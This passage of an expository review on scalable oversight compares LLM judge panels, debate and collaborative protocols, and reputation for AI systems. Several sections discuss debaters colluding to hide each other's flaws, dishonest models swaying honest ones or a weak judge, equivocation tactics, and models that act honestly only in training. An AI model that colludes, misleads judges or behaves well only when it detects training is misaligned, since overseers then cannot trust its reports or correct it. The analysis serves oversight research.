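Discussion uses the most compute in the table and is never the most accurate. On hard arithmetic problems, though, Qwen scored only 43.5% with the longer answer, compared with 58.8% with discussion and 61.0% with separate revision. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found that discussion beat one long chain of reasoning on GSM8K, by 4.9 points with one small model and 9.9 with another. But separate samples gave the same advantage. At six budgets, the difference between discussion and self-consistency stayed between −0.4 and +0.7 points. Several attempts can be worth the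 compute, but these experiments give little sign that the attempts need to be shared.

Another alternative to a panel is to have a stronger model choose among weaker models' drafts. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) had five small models draft answers to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the most elaborate rival procedure, a defender argued for each draft in opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o picked. The baseline won 82.5% of the time and the debate procedure won 13.8%. The debate also used about two and a half times as many tokens (15,884 against 6,400).

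That gap is probably inflated, because GPT-4o also decided which procedure had won. In the baseline, it picked the draft it rated highest and later rated that draft again, so it was likely to favor the same draft. The 270 questions had reference answers, but the headline figure counts GPT-4o's preferences, not correct answers. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 68.4% of the verdicts. The other two procedures in the benchmark did even worse, but they used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to rank or score the drafts with no exchange between models, so they don't show whether conferring helps. The cost comparison still holds, and it is reasonable to suspect that arguments about drafts don't help a judge that can read the drafts itself.

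### When the judges know different things

In all these panels, every member read the same question and nothing else. *PACE* includes a short proof that messages between such members cannot add information about the right answer, because everything in them comes from chance or from material every member already had. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from the messages.

The proof rules out a gain from pooling evidence, but real judges are not ideal reasoners, so a gain from extra thinking remains possible. On the bridge panel, the postman's sum added no evidence, since all the numbers were already in the transcript, but it still corrected the teacher. Sampling judges separately also provides extra thinking, usually with less compute.

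So discussion has its best chance when each model holds different evidence, as in the hidden profiles that psychologists use with human groups. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran such tasks with nine language models. After each round they compared the answer a model gave the group with the answer it gave to a separate query that promised to show it to nobody. This let them estimate three rates:

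- *c*, how often a model that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway;
- *a*, how often its private answer then moves to the majority's as well;
- *γ*, how often models that see dissent move to the right answer, minus how often they move away from it.

In their model of the process, a small minority with the right answer grows when (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, that is, when open dissent corrects more members than silent conformity converts. The turning point is

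*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, *c*\* is about 0.55, so a group can recover from a wrong majority if its dissenters give way in public 40% of the time, but not if they do so 70% of the time.

The measured gains from discussion shrank as *c* rose above the group's own threshold. Telling models to answer honestly lowered *c*, and telling them to value cohesion raised it. Forcing dissenters to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain. Forbidding them to state it helped only one of the four models, because the other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

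Models that reason at length before answering did not do better in this experiment. They voiced dissent more often, but they also switched their private answers to the majority's more often, and they tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer. Switching the reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The models could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a full argument between them would affect their answers.

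Giving the models different evidence doesn't guarantee that discussion will help, either. In *PACE*'s hidden-profile test with an open-weight model, discussion did better than pooling separate answers, which took less compute, but worse than random guessing among the four options. It also did worse than a control in which the models received messages with mismatched content.

### Yielding to numbers and yielding to reasons

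Hao and colleagues ran three conditions that help distinguish judges convinced by an argument from judges that gave way to the majority. They looked at 5,200 cases, one for each copy of GPT-4o on each question where the copies disagreed. In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, so counting every change during a discussion as influence would badly overstate how much the copies influence each other.

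That left 3,277 cases in which the copy did not change its answer on its own. In 960 of them, it adopted another copy's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. In another 487, it did so only when it also saw reasons. About two thirds of the adoptions therefore required no argument.

| What the copy saw | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 349 | 295 | 316 |
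| Gave way only with reasons | 146 | 166 | 175 |

One would hope for a better record in the second row. These copies had already held out against the bare answers, and the reasons that finally moved them led to a wrong answer slightly more often than to a right one. (The difference is small enough to be chance.)

The counts partly depend on which answers were available, because about half the copies that started wrong and kept their answer had no right answer to adopt. When a right answer was available, and after adjusting for how many copies backed each side, 33.1% of copies that started wrong switched to it after seeing only answers. Among copies that started right, 24.4% switched to a wrong one. Adding reasons raised the first figure to 40.4% and the second to 32.1%. Reasons made right and wrong answers more persuasive by about the same amount, when they should have helped right answers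 more.

The number of peers who were correct mattered far more. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed a model answers attributed to four other copies of itself, using the answer key to control how many were right. The model's accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were, so a panel with only one correct judge will usually settle on a wrong answer.

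Following a majority sometimes helps a group. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) sorted cases of majority-following by whether the majority's answer was better or worse than the one it replaced. Groups gained when it was better and lost when it was worse, and the loss was especially quick in groups of language models. But nobody can tell the two cases apart during the discussion without knowing the correct answer.

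Conformity also depends on how hard the question is. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and about 32% of their responses followed the actors. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 language models against a unanimous wrong majority on nine tasks. Models that could solve more than 70% of the items unaided followed the majority only about 5% of the time when they reasoned step by step. Smaller models conformed more, as did models on tasks they were bad at. This is a problem for oversight, because people want panels precisely for work that the members find hard to judge.

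### Why AI judges make the same mistakes

Having judges answer separately and then vote avoids the pressure to conform, but the judges may still share errors. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share any misconceptions those weights contain. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's outputs. Judges on a panel also normally get the same instructions, so a vague criterion can mislead them all in the same direction.

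In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how much the errors of five AI judges overlapped on 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks. The judges applied rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as whether an essay's grammar is good. Three were low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, so one might expect them to make different errors from the language models.

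Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 graded judgments on which Jev was most confidently wrong and checked the three language models' answers. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is inevitable, because judges that are all a bit harsh will often be wrong in the same way. To allow for this, they counted how often each language model gave that same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. On that basis, independent errors would have produced 50.3% repetition. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% observed and 47.9% expected. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often (94.8%).

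On every set of graded criteria, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human raters. For a set of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human labels are open to criticism too, because on one benchmark, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer predicted the human ratings about as well as any judge did. Rao and Callison-Burch list shared training, unstated rating conventions and overly literal reading among the possible causes of the gap in agreement, but say their data cannot distinguish them.

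Combining the judges' verdicts into a jury did not significantly improve on the most accurate single judge under any condition tested. This is a demanding standard, because the comparison used the answer key to identify the best judge. An overseer who doesn't know which judge is best may still want a jury to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. But the result is evidence against expecting several mediocre judges to perform as well together as one good judge.

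The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the problem. A standard formula shows how much overlap that would take. If every pair of *n* judges has errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when *ρ* is about 0.44. At that correlation a panel of any size is worth less than 2.3, so the tenth judge and the hundredth are nearly useless.

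Getting AI judges to agree more with each other may not bring them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. For summaries of news articles, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a standard measure, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other benchmarks, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets the researchers had set in advance.

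### Who sits on the panel, and when it votes

Choosing judges from different companies is weak protection against shared errors. It would be better to test candidate judges on work of known quality and choose ones that are right where the others are wrong, even if this lowers average accuracy somewhat. Mixing models does seem to help once discussion starts. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. However, taking separate samples and holding a vote worked at least as well on the same budget.

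The case for voting first is fairly strong. Separate votes take little compute, they preserve any independence the judges have, and a split shows where more work might help. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the five copies disagreed on only 1,048 of the 4,900 questions, so a panel could skip discussion on almost four fifths of them. It would miss the errors that all five shared, but discussion among the same five would probably miss most of those too. If the panel does confer, it should keep the first ballot, and there should be some reason to expect the judges to learn from each other, such as access to different documents or tools.

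*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg et al., 2025) compared ways for agents in a discussion to reach a decision. Voting did 13.2% better than consensus on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8% better than voting on knowledge tasks. Adding agents improved performance, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote reduced it. Having every agent draft its own answer first improved performance by up to 3.3%. Because the study didn't compare discussion with no discussion, it doesn't overturn the equal-compute results, but it does support short discussions that start from separate drafts.

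The main evidence for making AI judges agree is the small advantage of consensus on knowledge questions. The evidence against it is that accuracy fell when Carro and colleagues required consensus after a debate, and that a lone correct copy easily gives way. Most of the danger comes from making judges talk until they agree. Requiring unanimity among separate votes is a different rule, and it can be sensible when approving bad work is worse than rejecting good work. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found four AI judges more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. In an exploratory result on 50 items, approving an answer only when all four judges did looked better than a majority vote.

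## Should debaters compete or share a goal?

The judges on a panel can all gain from a correct verdict, but the two debaters in the original design by Irving and colleagues can't both gain from one, because their rewards are zero-sum.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a debater gets −1 if it lets the judge accept its opponent's false claim and 1 if it exposes the claim. So even a debater whose only goal is to win has a reason to expose false claims, as long as that is the best way to win.

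Suppose the developer instead gives each debater a reward of 1 if the judge finds nothing wrong with its answer, and 0 otherwise. Each answer contains a flaw that only the other debater would notice. If both keep quiet, each gets 1. If B exposes A's flaw, B gains nothing, and A may expose B's flaw in return, which leaves both with 0. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe this bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They warn that the bargain could arise whenever the rewards aren't zero-sum, for example if both debaters lose when a debate is inconclusive.

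In a strictly zero-sum game this kind of collusion is pointless, because no outcome gives both sides a higher reward. But a trained model may end up with aims that its rewards were not meant to produce. Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same weights, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. This makes the match fair, but the two copies also share their blind spots and, if the model has an aim of its own, probably that aim too.

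### When talk conveys nothing

Rivalry helps only if the judge can learn something from what the debaters say. Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey to a listener who wants something different.

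Suppose a bridge repair will cost between nothing and £100,000, with every figure equally likely, and only the builder knows the figure. The client wants to set aside exactly the right sum, but the builder wants the client to set aside £10,000 more than that. Each party's loss grows with the square of the difference between the sum set aside and the sum they want.

If the client believed exact figures, the builder would always add £10,000, so the client can't trust them. The builder can credibly say only whether the repair will cost more or less than £30,000. The client then sets aside the middle of the range, which is £65,000 for "more" and £15,000 for "less". If the true cost is exactly £30,000, the builder wants the client to set aside £40,000. Both sums are £25,000 away from that, so the builder has no reason to prefer either message. The builder prefers to say "less" when the true cost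 is lower and "more" when it is higher, because the client then sets aside a sum closer to what the builder wants.

The further apart the builder's and client's interests are, the less the builder can convey. Once the builder wants at least £25,000 extra, no message conveys anything. The same happens if the client only has to approve or reject a design and the builder earns money from every approval. The builder will call the design sound whether or not it is, so the client learns nothing.

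The result assumes that the client knows what the builder wants, can't check any claim, and can't commit in advance to a way of responding. It also assumes that the two deal with each other only once, so a reputation for honesty has no value.

Adding a rival adviser doesn't solve the problem if the listener still can't check anything. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI debate and shows that a competitive debate always has a stable outcome in which the messages carry no information about the right answer. So competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge will do better than by ignoring the debate.

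These assumptions seem to support an even stronger conclusion, that if both debaters play perfectly, A is as likely to win when it is wrong as when it is right. If the judge can check nothing and the debaters' rewards depend only on who wins, both A and B can say exactly the same things whether or not A is right, so they are playing the same game in either case.

Debate did help judges in some of the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues accept those results. Something that the cheap-talk model leaves out must explain them. The most likely explanations are that judges had quotations they could trust, and that the models argued less well for false answers than for true ones. Better training might remove the second advantage.

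### What checkable evidence changes

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose a bridge passed seven load tests and failed three. A builder who wants the bridge approved shows the client the seven passes, and a rival who wants it rejected shows the three failures. The client then has all ten results, even without knowing how many tests there were or what either adviser wanted.

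The client can manage with one adviser only if the client is well informed and suspicious. If the client knows that there were ten tests and counts every missing result as a failure, the builder gains nothing by hiding a result. Rivalry between advisers can replace this knowledge, which matters for scalable oversight because a weak judge often won't know what is missing.

As with the advocates in a science court, this works only for facts that help an adviser who knows them and can prove them, and only if the listener has the time and ability to understand the proof.

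### How long does a debate need to be?

Kovařík and Carey built a model of AI debate in which the evidence is checkable but time is short. The world consists of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and both debaters know all of them. Each debater names an answer, also between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, for *N* turns each. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them perfectly, and ends with a belief *b*. If the answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the payoff for debater 1 is

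|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|,

and debater 2 gets the negative of this. With a final belief of 0.7 and answers of 0.6 and 0.2, debater 1 gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and debater 2 gets −0.4. The model ignores lies about features, because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it and punish the liar.

If the right answer depends on *N* features or fewer, truth wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With one more feature, the debate can fail. Suppose a bridge is safe only if four welds are all sound, and they are. The judge initially thinks that each weld is as likely to be bad as sound. An honest debater with four turns can show all four welds, but if it has only three, the opponent can talk about something irrelevant, such as the paint, and leave the judge thinking that the bridge has a 50% chance of being safe. If the judge initially thought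 that sound welds were very rare, its final estimate could be close to zero.

For some questions, partial evidence is useless. If a lamp has four switches, and flipping any one of them turns it on or off, a judge who knows the positions of only three can't tell whether the lamp is on. In other cases, the judge may be confident after every turn but change sides each time, which Irving and colleagues took as a sign that debate isn't working. A dishonest debater can also raise a problem that looks fatal but has an obscure solution, and the honest debater then needs at least one turn to explain it away.

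Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from the model. If changing who speaks first greatly changes the result, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. Gemma-3-4B, the small judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment, failed this test badly.

Debate does better in the model when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose the judge begins with even odds. The true side has arguments that multiply the odds in its favour by 8, 4 and 2, and the false side has arguments that divide them by 4 and 2. Both sides use their strongest arguments first. After one turn each, the odds are 2 to 1 for the truth, or 67%. After two turns each, they are 4 to 1, or 80%. The true side's third argument raises them to 8 to 1, or 89%, which is what all the evidence supports. Stopping early still gives the right verdict here, but it could give the wrong one if the false side had one strong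 argument and the true side had many weak ones.

Zero-sum rewards don't ensure honesty without further conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets two. Honest answers must be the best strategy for both debaters when each responds as well as possible to the other, and this must still hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation. An obfuscated argument violates the second condition because it contains a flaw that neither debater could feasibly find. In the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, one model breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each claim a probability. The reward rule is meant to make obfuscated arguments lose.

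### Helping debaters settle their disagreement

Disagreement Resolution, the mediation-based protocol in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, works as follows:

1. Two strong models answer a question separately and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's answer and lists every point of conflict, such as a number, a concept or an unstated assumption.
3. For each conflict, it decides whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither is convincing.
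4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, restates its reasons, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
5. The models repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree or have had five turns.
6. A weaker judge reads their final positions and gives the verdict. The judge may reject an answer even if both models agree on it.

The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. One test question asks for the intermediate result needed to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. One model chose 6 and pointed out that 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. The other chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether each calculation uses all four numbers. The first uses only three, which someone can check even if they could never have found the solution themselves.

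The researchers tested the protocol on three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 academic disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). They kept 620 questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the competing debate protocol, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only 19.6% of the time without help. The table shows the two judges' average accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent.

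| Models | Questions | Better model alone | Separate advice from both | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 60% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 69% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 64% | 57% | 40% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 65% | 56% | 58% | 76% |
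| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | SuperGPQA | 68% | 55% | 44% | 66% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Humanity's Last Exam | 61% | 53% | 37% | 61% |

Overall, Disagreement Resolution was right 62.1% of the time and debate 49.2%. This is a large difference, but debate did no better than tossing a coin, which would have scored 50% because one of the two answers was always right. Accepting the better model's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution. The same model in each pair was better on all three sets, so a developer could probably have identified it with a short test.

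Disagreement Resolution fared better in a further comparison, for which the researchers removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that neither was the obvious one to trust. It averaged about 59% over the twelve combinations of models, judge and question set, while debate averaged about 42%. The models evidently benefited from each other's reasons, because neither could have scored much above 50% alone.

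The weak judge contributed very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Since more than a third of the final answers were wrong, it accepted false agreements almost as readily as true ones. Disagreement Resolution makes the judge's task easier mostly by leaving the decision to the models that the judge is supposed to oversee.

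A theorem shows that the protocol beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate enough. The proof guarantees that both models end up right at least 1 − 8*β* of the time, where *β* is the average squared error in their stated confidence. Guaranteeing even the 62% achieved in the experiment would require *β* below 0.05. The measured errors were higher, at 0.07 to 0.14 when a model ended a turn with the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when it ended with a wrong one, so the theorem doesn't explain the results. A model that always reported high confidence, which the researchers counted as 75%, would have errors of 0.06 and 0.56. The models were therefore nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

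In a test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges. Debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger tiers of judges. A judge who can follow the argument may learn more from hearing both sides than from being told that they agree.

### Collaboration in finding errors

Chen and colleagues kept the two sides but changed their goal. Two different models separately checked whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error, and if they agreed, their answer was final. If they disagreed, each defended its own answer but also had to look for evidence the other had missed, accept the other's valid points, name a possible weakness in its own case and report its confidence. A program checked whether quotations matched the source. A judge then read the exchange and decided.

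In theory, each model's payoff is how much information its message adds about the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this arrangement is at least as good as competition, but they compare the worst stable outcome for the judge under competition with the best one under collaboration. The payoff would also be hard to use where oversight is most needed, because nobody can measure how informative a message is about an answer that nobody knows. A developer could use it in training on questions with known answers and hope that the behavior carries over to other questions.

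The table shows F2 scores, averaged over ten runs. The score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, with recall *R*, the share of errors that the checker finds:

F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*).

This formula gives recall more weight. In the protocols that had a judge, the first model in each pair also filled that role. In the consensus column, the models revised their answers to try to agree.

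| Pair | Better model alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration beat competition by 12 to 37 points, but it beat the better model in each pair working alone by at most 2.6 points, and with one pair it did worse than that model. Some of its lead over competition came from skipping the exchange when the models already agreed. Adding that rule to the competitive version improved its scores, but they were still lower than the collaborative version's with every pair. Collaboration also beat repeated sampling from one model with a similar number of tokens, which many forms of AI discussion fail to do.

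The F2 scores are less impressive than they look, because a checker that flagged every response would beat every score in the table. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so that checker would have 62% precision and 100% recall, giving it an F2 score of about 89. An F2 score therefore can't distinguish better judgment from a greater readiness to find fault. Competition did badly partly because its judges missed many errors, a serious failure in an overseer, but the table doesn't show that collaborating models were better at telling good work from bad.

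Collaboration also depended on differences in the models' knowledge. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaboration scored 80.9 in a single run, compared with 82.2 for one copy working alone. Partners should be different enough to catch each other's mistakes. The advice for competing debaters is instead to give them the same weights, so that they are equally strong and neither can lie without being caught.

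Removing the quotation checks, confidence reports and self-criticism together lowered the collaborative score by less than a point. The drop was probably small because these models weren't trying to deceive anyone. One might expect a larger drop from the economic theory, in which checkable evidence protects the listener.

### What has to be true of the models

Both collaborative protocols rely on debaters that aim for the right answer, or at least follow an instruction to look for it. Disagreement Resolution states this assumption and adds that its protocol and debate are "similarly vulnerable" to a dishonest model. That seems right if both models are dishonest and have the same aim, since they could agree on a false answer under Disagreement Resolution or stage a harmless argument in a debate.

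The case for a shared goal is less convincing if only one of the models is dishonest. In a debate, the honest model must keep arguing for its answer, so the judge at least hears the objection. In Disagreement Resolution, the dishonest model can persuade the honest one to change its answer, and the judge then sees two experts agreeing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about a quarter of its recorded moves, even though its partner wasn't trying to mislead it. But hearing an objection only helps a judge who can assess it, and the weak judges in that experiment did no better than chance.

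| What the models are like | With a shared goal | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Both seek the right answer but make different mistakes | They can correct each other | One has to defend a wrong answer |
| Each seeks its own reward | They may profit from each other's silence | Each has a reason to expose the other |
| One is honest and one is not | The honest one may give way | The honest one keeps objecting |
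| Both are dishonest and have the same aim | They agree on a false answer | They stage a debate |
| Both make the same mistake | They agree on it | Neither points it out |

For today's ordinary models, the evidence favours collaboration between different models on questions that a weak judge can't follow. Competition makes more sense when a developer suspects the models will pursue reward at the expense of accuracy, provided the judge can check the decisive evidence. Neither approach defends against models that coordinate to deceive.

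The experiments can't establish how either protocol would perform under real incentives, because the models weren't rewarded. The researchers told some models to win and others to cooperate, then measured how well they followed those instructions. A model trained to win might argue very differently, and one trained on a shared reward might learn to stay silent in return for the other debater's silence.

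A direct test would be to secretly make one of the models dishonest. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) mentions earlier work that put an adversary into a collaborative discussion to worsen its performance. The experiments on Disagreement Resolution and on collaborative error detection included no such adversary. Developers could also combine the two approaches by letting two different models agree on what they can, then rewarding a third only if it finds an error in their agreed answer. The third model would have no stake in the agreement, but the judge would still need a way to check any error it claimed to find.

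## Does it matter whether participants keep the same identity?

Suppose the engineer who advised the bridge panel had advised forty panels before it, and later inspections showed she was right in thirty-six cases. The teacher, the baker and the postman would then have a reason to believe her even if they couldn't follow the engineering. She would also have a reason to be careful, because she would lose the next panel's trust if she gave a bad answer, and someone could come back and ask her to account for it. Reputation can have these two effects only if participants keep the same identity.

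Game theory gives a condition for the disciplining effect. Suppose a lie gains *g* once and costs *L* in every later round, because people trust the liar less. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the speaker puts on the next round compared with the present one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. The future cost of the lie is *δL* + *δ*²*L* + *δ*³*L* and so on, which adds up to *δL*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty therefore pays when

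*δL*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*.

With *g* = 3 and *L* = 1, *δ* must reach 0.75. At that value, the later rounds together count as much as three present rounds, which just offsets the gain. For a participant with no later round, *δ* is 0, so lying is worthwhile if it brings any gain.

The condition assumes that every lie is discovered. If only half are, the expected penalty halves and *δ* must reach about 0.86. If one in ten is, *δ* must reach about 0.97. This is a serious weakness in scalable oversight, where judges may never learn who was right. A liar can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, which takes an AI system almost no effort.

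Persistent identities can also sustain the bargain that Kovařík and Carey warned about, in which debaters keep quiet about each other's flaws. Suppose a debater gains 1 today by exposing a flaw, but loses 1 in every later debate because its opponent retaliates. By the same formula, staying silent is at least as good for the debater once *δ* reaches 0.5. Giving each debater a new, unknown opponent every time would remove the threat of retaliation.

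### Do AI agents make good use of a record?

There is some evidence that language models use reputations badly. *CoopEval* (2026) tested them in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Playing repeatedly with the same partner sustained cooperation significantly better than information about a partner's past did. Adding higher-order information about that past made the results slightly worse. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, although the wording of the records may partly explain this.

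More memory may not help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall reduces AI agents' intent to cooperate. It also describes earlier work in which models often became unforgiving after a partner let them down.

A reputation is also useful only if it can be checked against the truth. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 repeatedly played Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. The organisers revealed everyone's role after each game, and the agents wrote notes about one another to use in later games. An oversight panel often never learns the truth. If nobody finds out whether the bridge calculation was right, a debater's record only shows how often judges believed that debater.

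### What counts as the same AI system?

A person's body, memories and name usually stay together, but an AI system's equivalents can be separated. The philosophy paper *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists changes that make identity hard to settle, such as moving to other hardware, transferring the conversation, switching to another model, or changing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also points out that ordinary users feel able to recognise Claude by its behaviour without settling any of these questions.

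| What stays the same | What may change | What its past record tells a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Instructions, conversation, memory | How copies of this model tend to behave |
| Running instance | Very little until it ends | How it has behaved since it started |
| Conversation | The model that continues it | What the participant has already claimed in this case |
| Stored memory | The model that reads it | Whatever earlier instances wrote down |
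| Assigned role, such as "Debater B" | The model that plays it | Possibly the conduct of several different models |

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes an AI system from its instances. Two people using ChatGPT at the same time use one system but separate instances, and by default what one instance does doesn't affect the other. Instances can also branch. Suppose someone copies Debater B's conversation halfway through the bridge debate and continues it before a second panel. The two instances share the same past, so if the original had malfunctioned before the split, the second panel would want to know. The paper suggests that an instance's identifier could include information about the instances it came from.

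It also matters whether participants remember past interactions. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) distinguishes systems that give a model only a fixed persona and the current situation from systems that also give it a growing record of past interactions. A debater without that record can have a reputation among its judges and not know about it.

To inform listeners, it is probably most useful to track the weights together with the instructions, because they largely determine how the next copy will behave. A developer can build a record for a model much faster than a person can build their own. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, and the test may take only a few hours. The engineer's forty cases give a margin of roughly nine points. But the model's record loses some of its value whenever the developer retrains the model, rewrites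 its instructions or gives it harder questions than those in the test.

Disciplining speakers is harder, because an instance that closes after the verdict has nothing to lose in later rounds unless it cares about what happens to other copies. Models don't necessarily treat copies of themselves as allies. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that neutral agents did not side more with a partisan agent that ran on the same model. This is mildly reassuring about collusion, although nobody had given these agents a reason to collude.

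### Training in place of reputation

Training can correct a debater's behavior even if no instance of the debater persists after the debate. Suppose Debater B misquotes a drawing and the judge notices. B loses and gets a reward of −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the next instance of B is less likely to make similar statements, even though it remembers nothing about this debate.

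This depends on whether lying earns more than the alternatives on average, not on the value of *δ*. When one set of weights plays both sides of a zero-sum debate, the average reward is zero. If judges catch a certain kind of misquotation 80% of the time, it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and training makes it rarer. If they catch it 30% of the time, it earns 0.4, and training makes it more common.

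Training also rewards the model at the time of the verdict. If a bridge cracks two years later, the engineer's reputation suffers, but a model in the engineer's place would already have been rewarded. The developer could correct the verdict and retrain the model, but only if the truth comes out.

Once the developer stops updating a model, a lie in a real case has no effect on the weights, and the model's honesty depends on habits it formed in training. These habits may not carry over to a case that looks different, or to a rare case where the model could gain an unusual amount by lying. A model that could tell real cases from training cases might be honest only in training.

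The two cases also differ in who can respond to a lie. Anyone who catches the engineer lying can stop trusting her, but only the developer can retrain the model. A judge or client who catches an AI debater lying has to be able to recognise it next time, so they still need it to have a persistent identity, even if the debater itself doesn't need one.

### Questioning a copy that can't remember

Some protocols work only because a participant lacks continuity. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people played the debaters and argued over tricky physics puzzles. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Unstructured debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention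 away from weak points. When the researchers broke the argument into smaller claims, they found that the dishonest debater could also change what their words meant.

One of their examples works roughly like this. A debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are correct, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. The debater can say that "between" includes 5 when its opponent attacks the second count, and that it excludes 5 when its opponent attacks the addition.

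Cross-examination stops this as follows:

1. The dishonest debater writes its argument.
2. The protocol saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
3. Outside the main debate, the opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy has not seen what happened next, and doesn't know what other copies have answered.
4. The opponent can repeat the question with fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and choose which answers to show the judge.
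5. If the copies agree on a meaning, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If they disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

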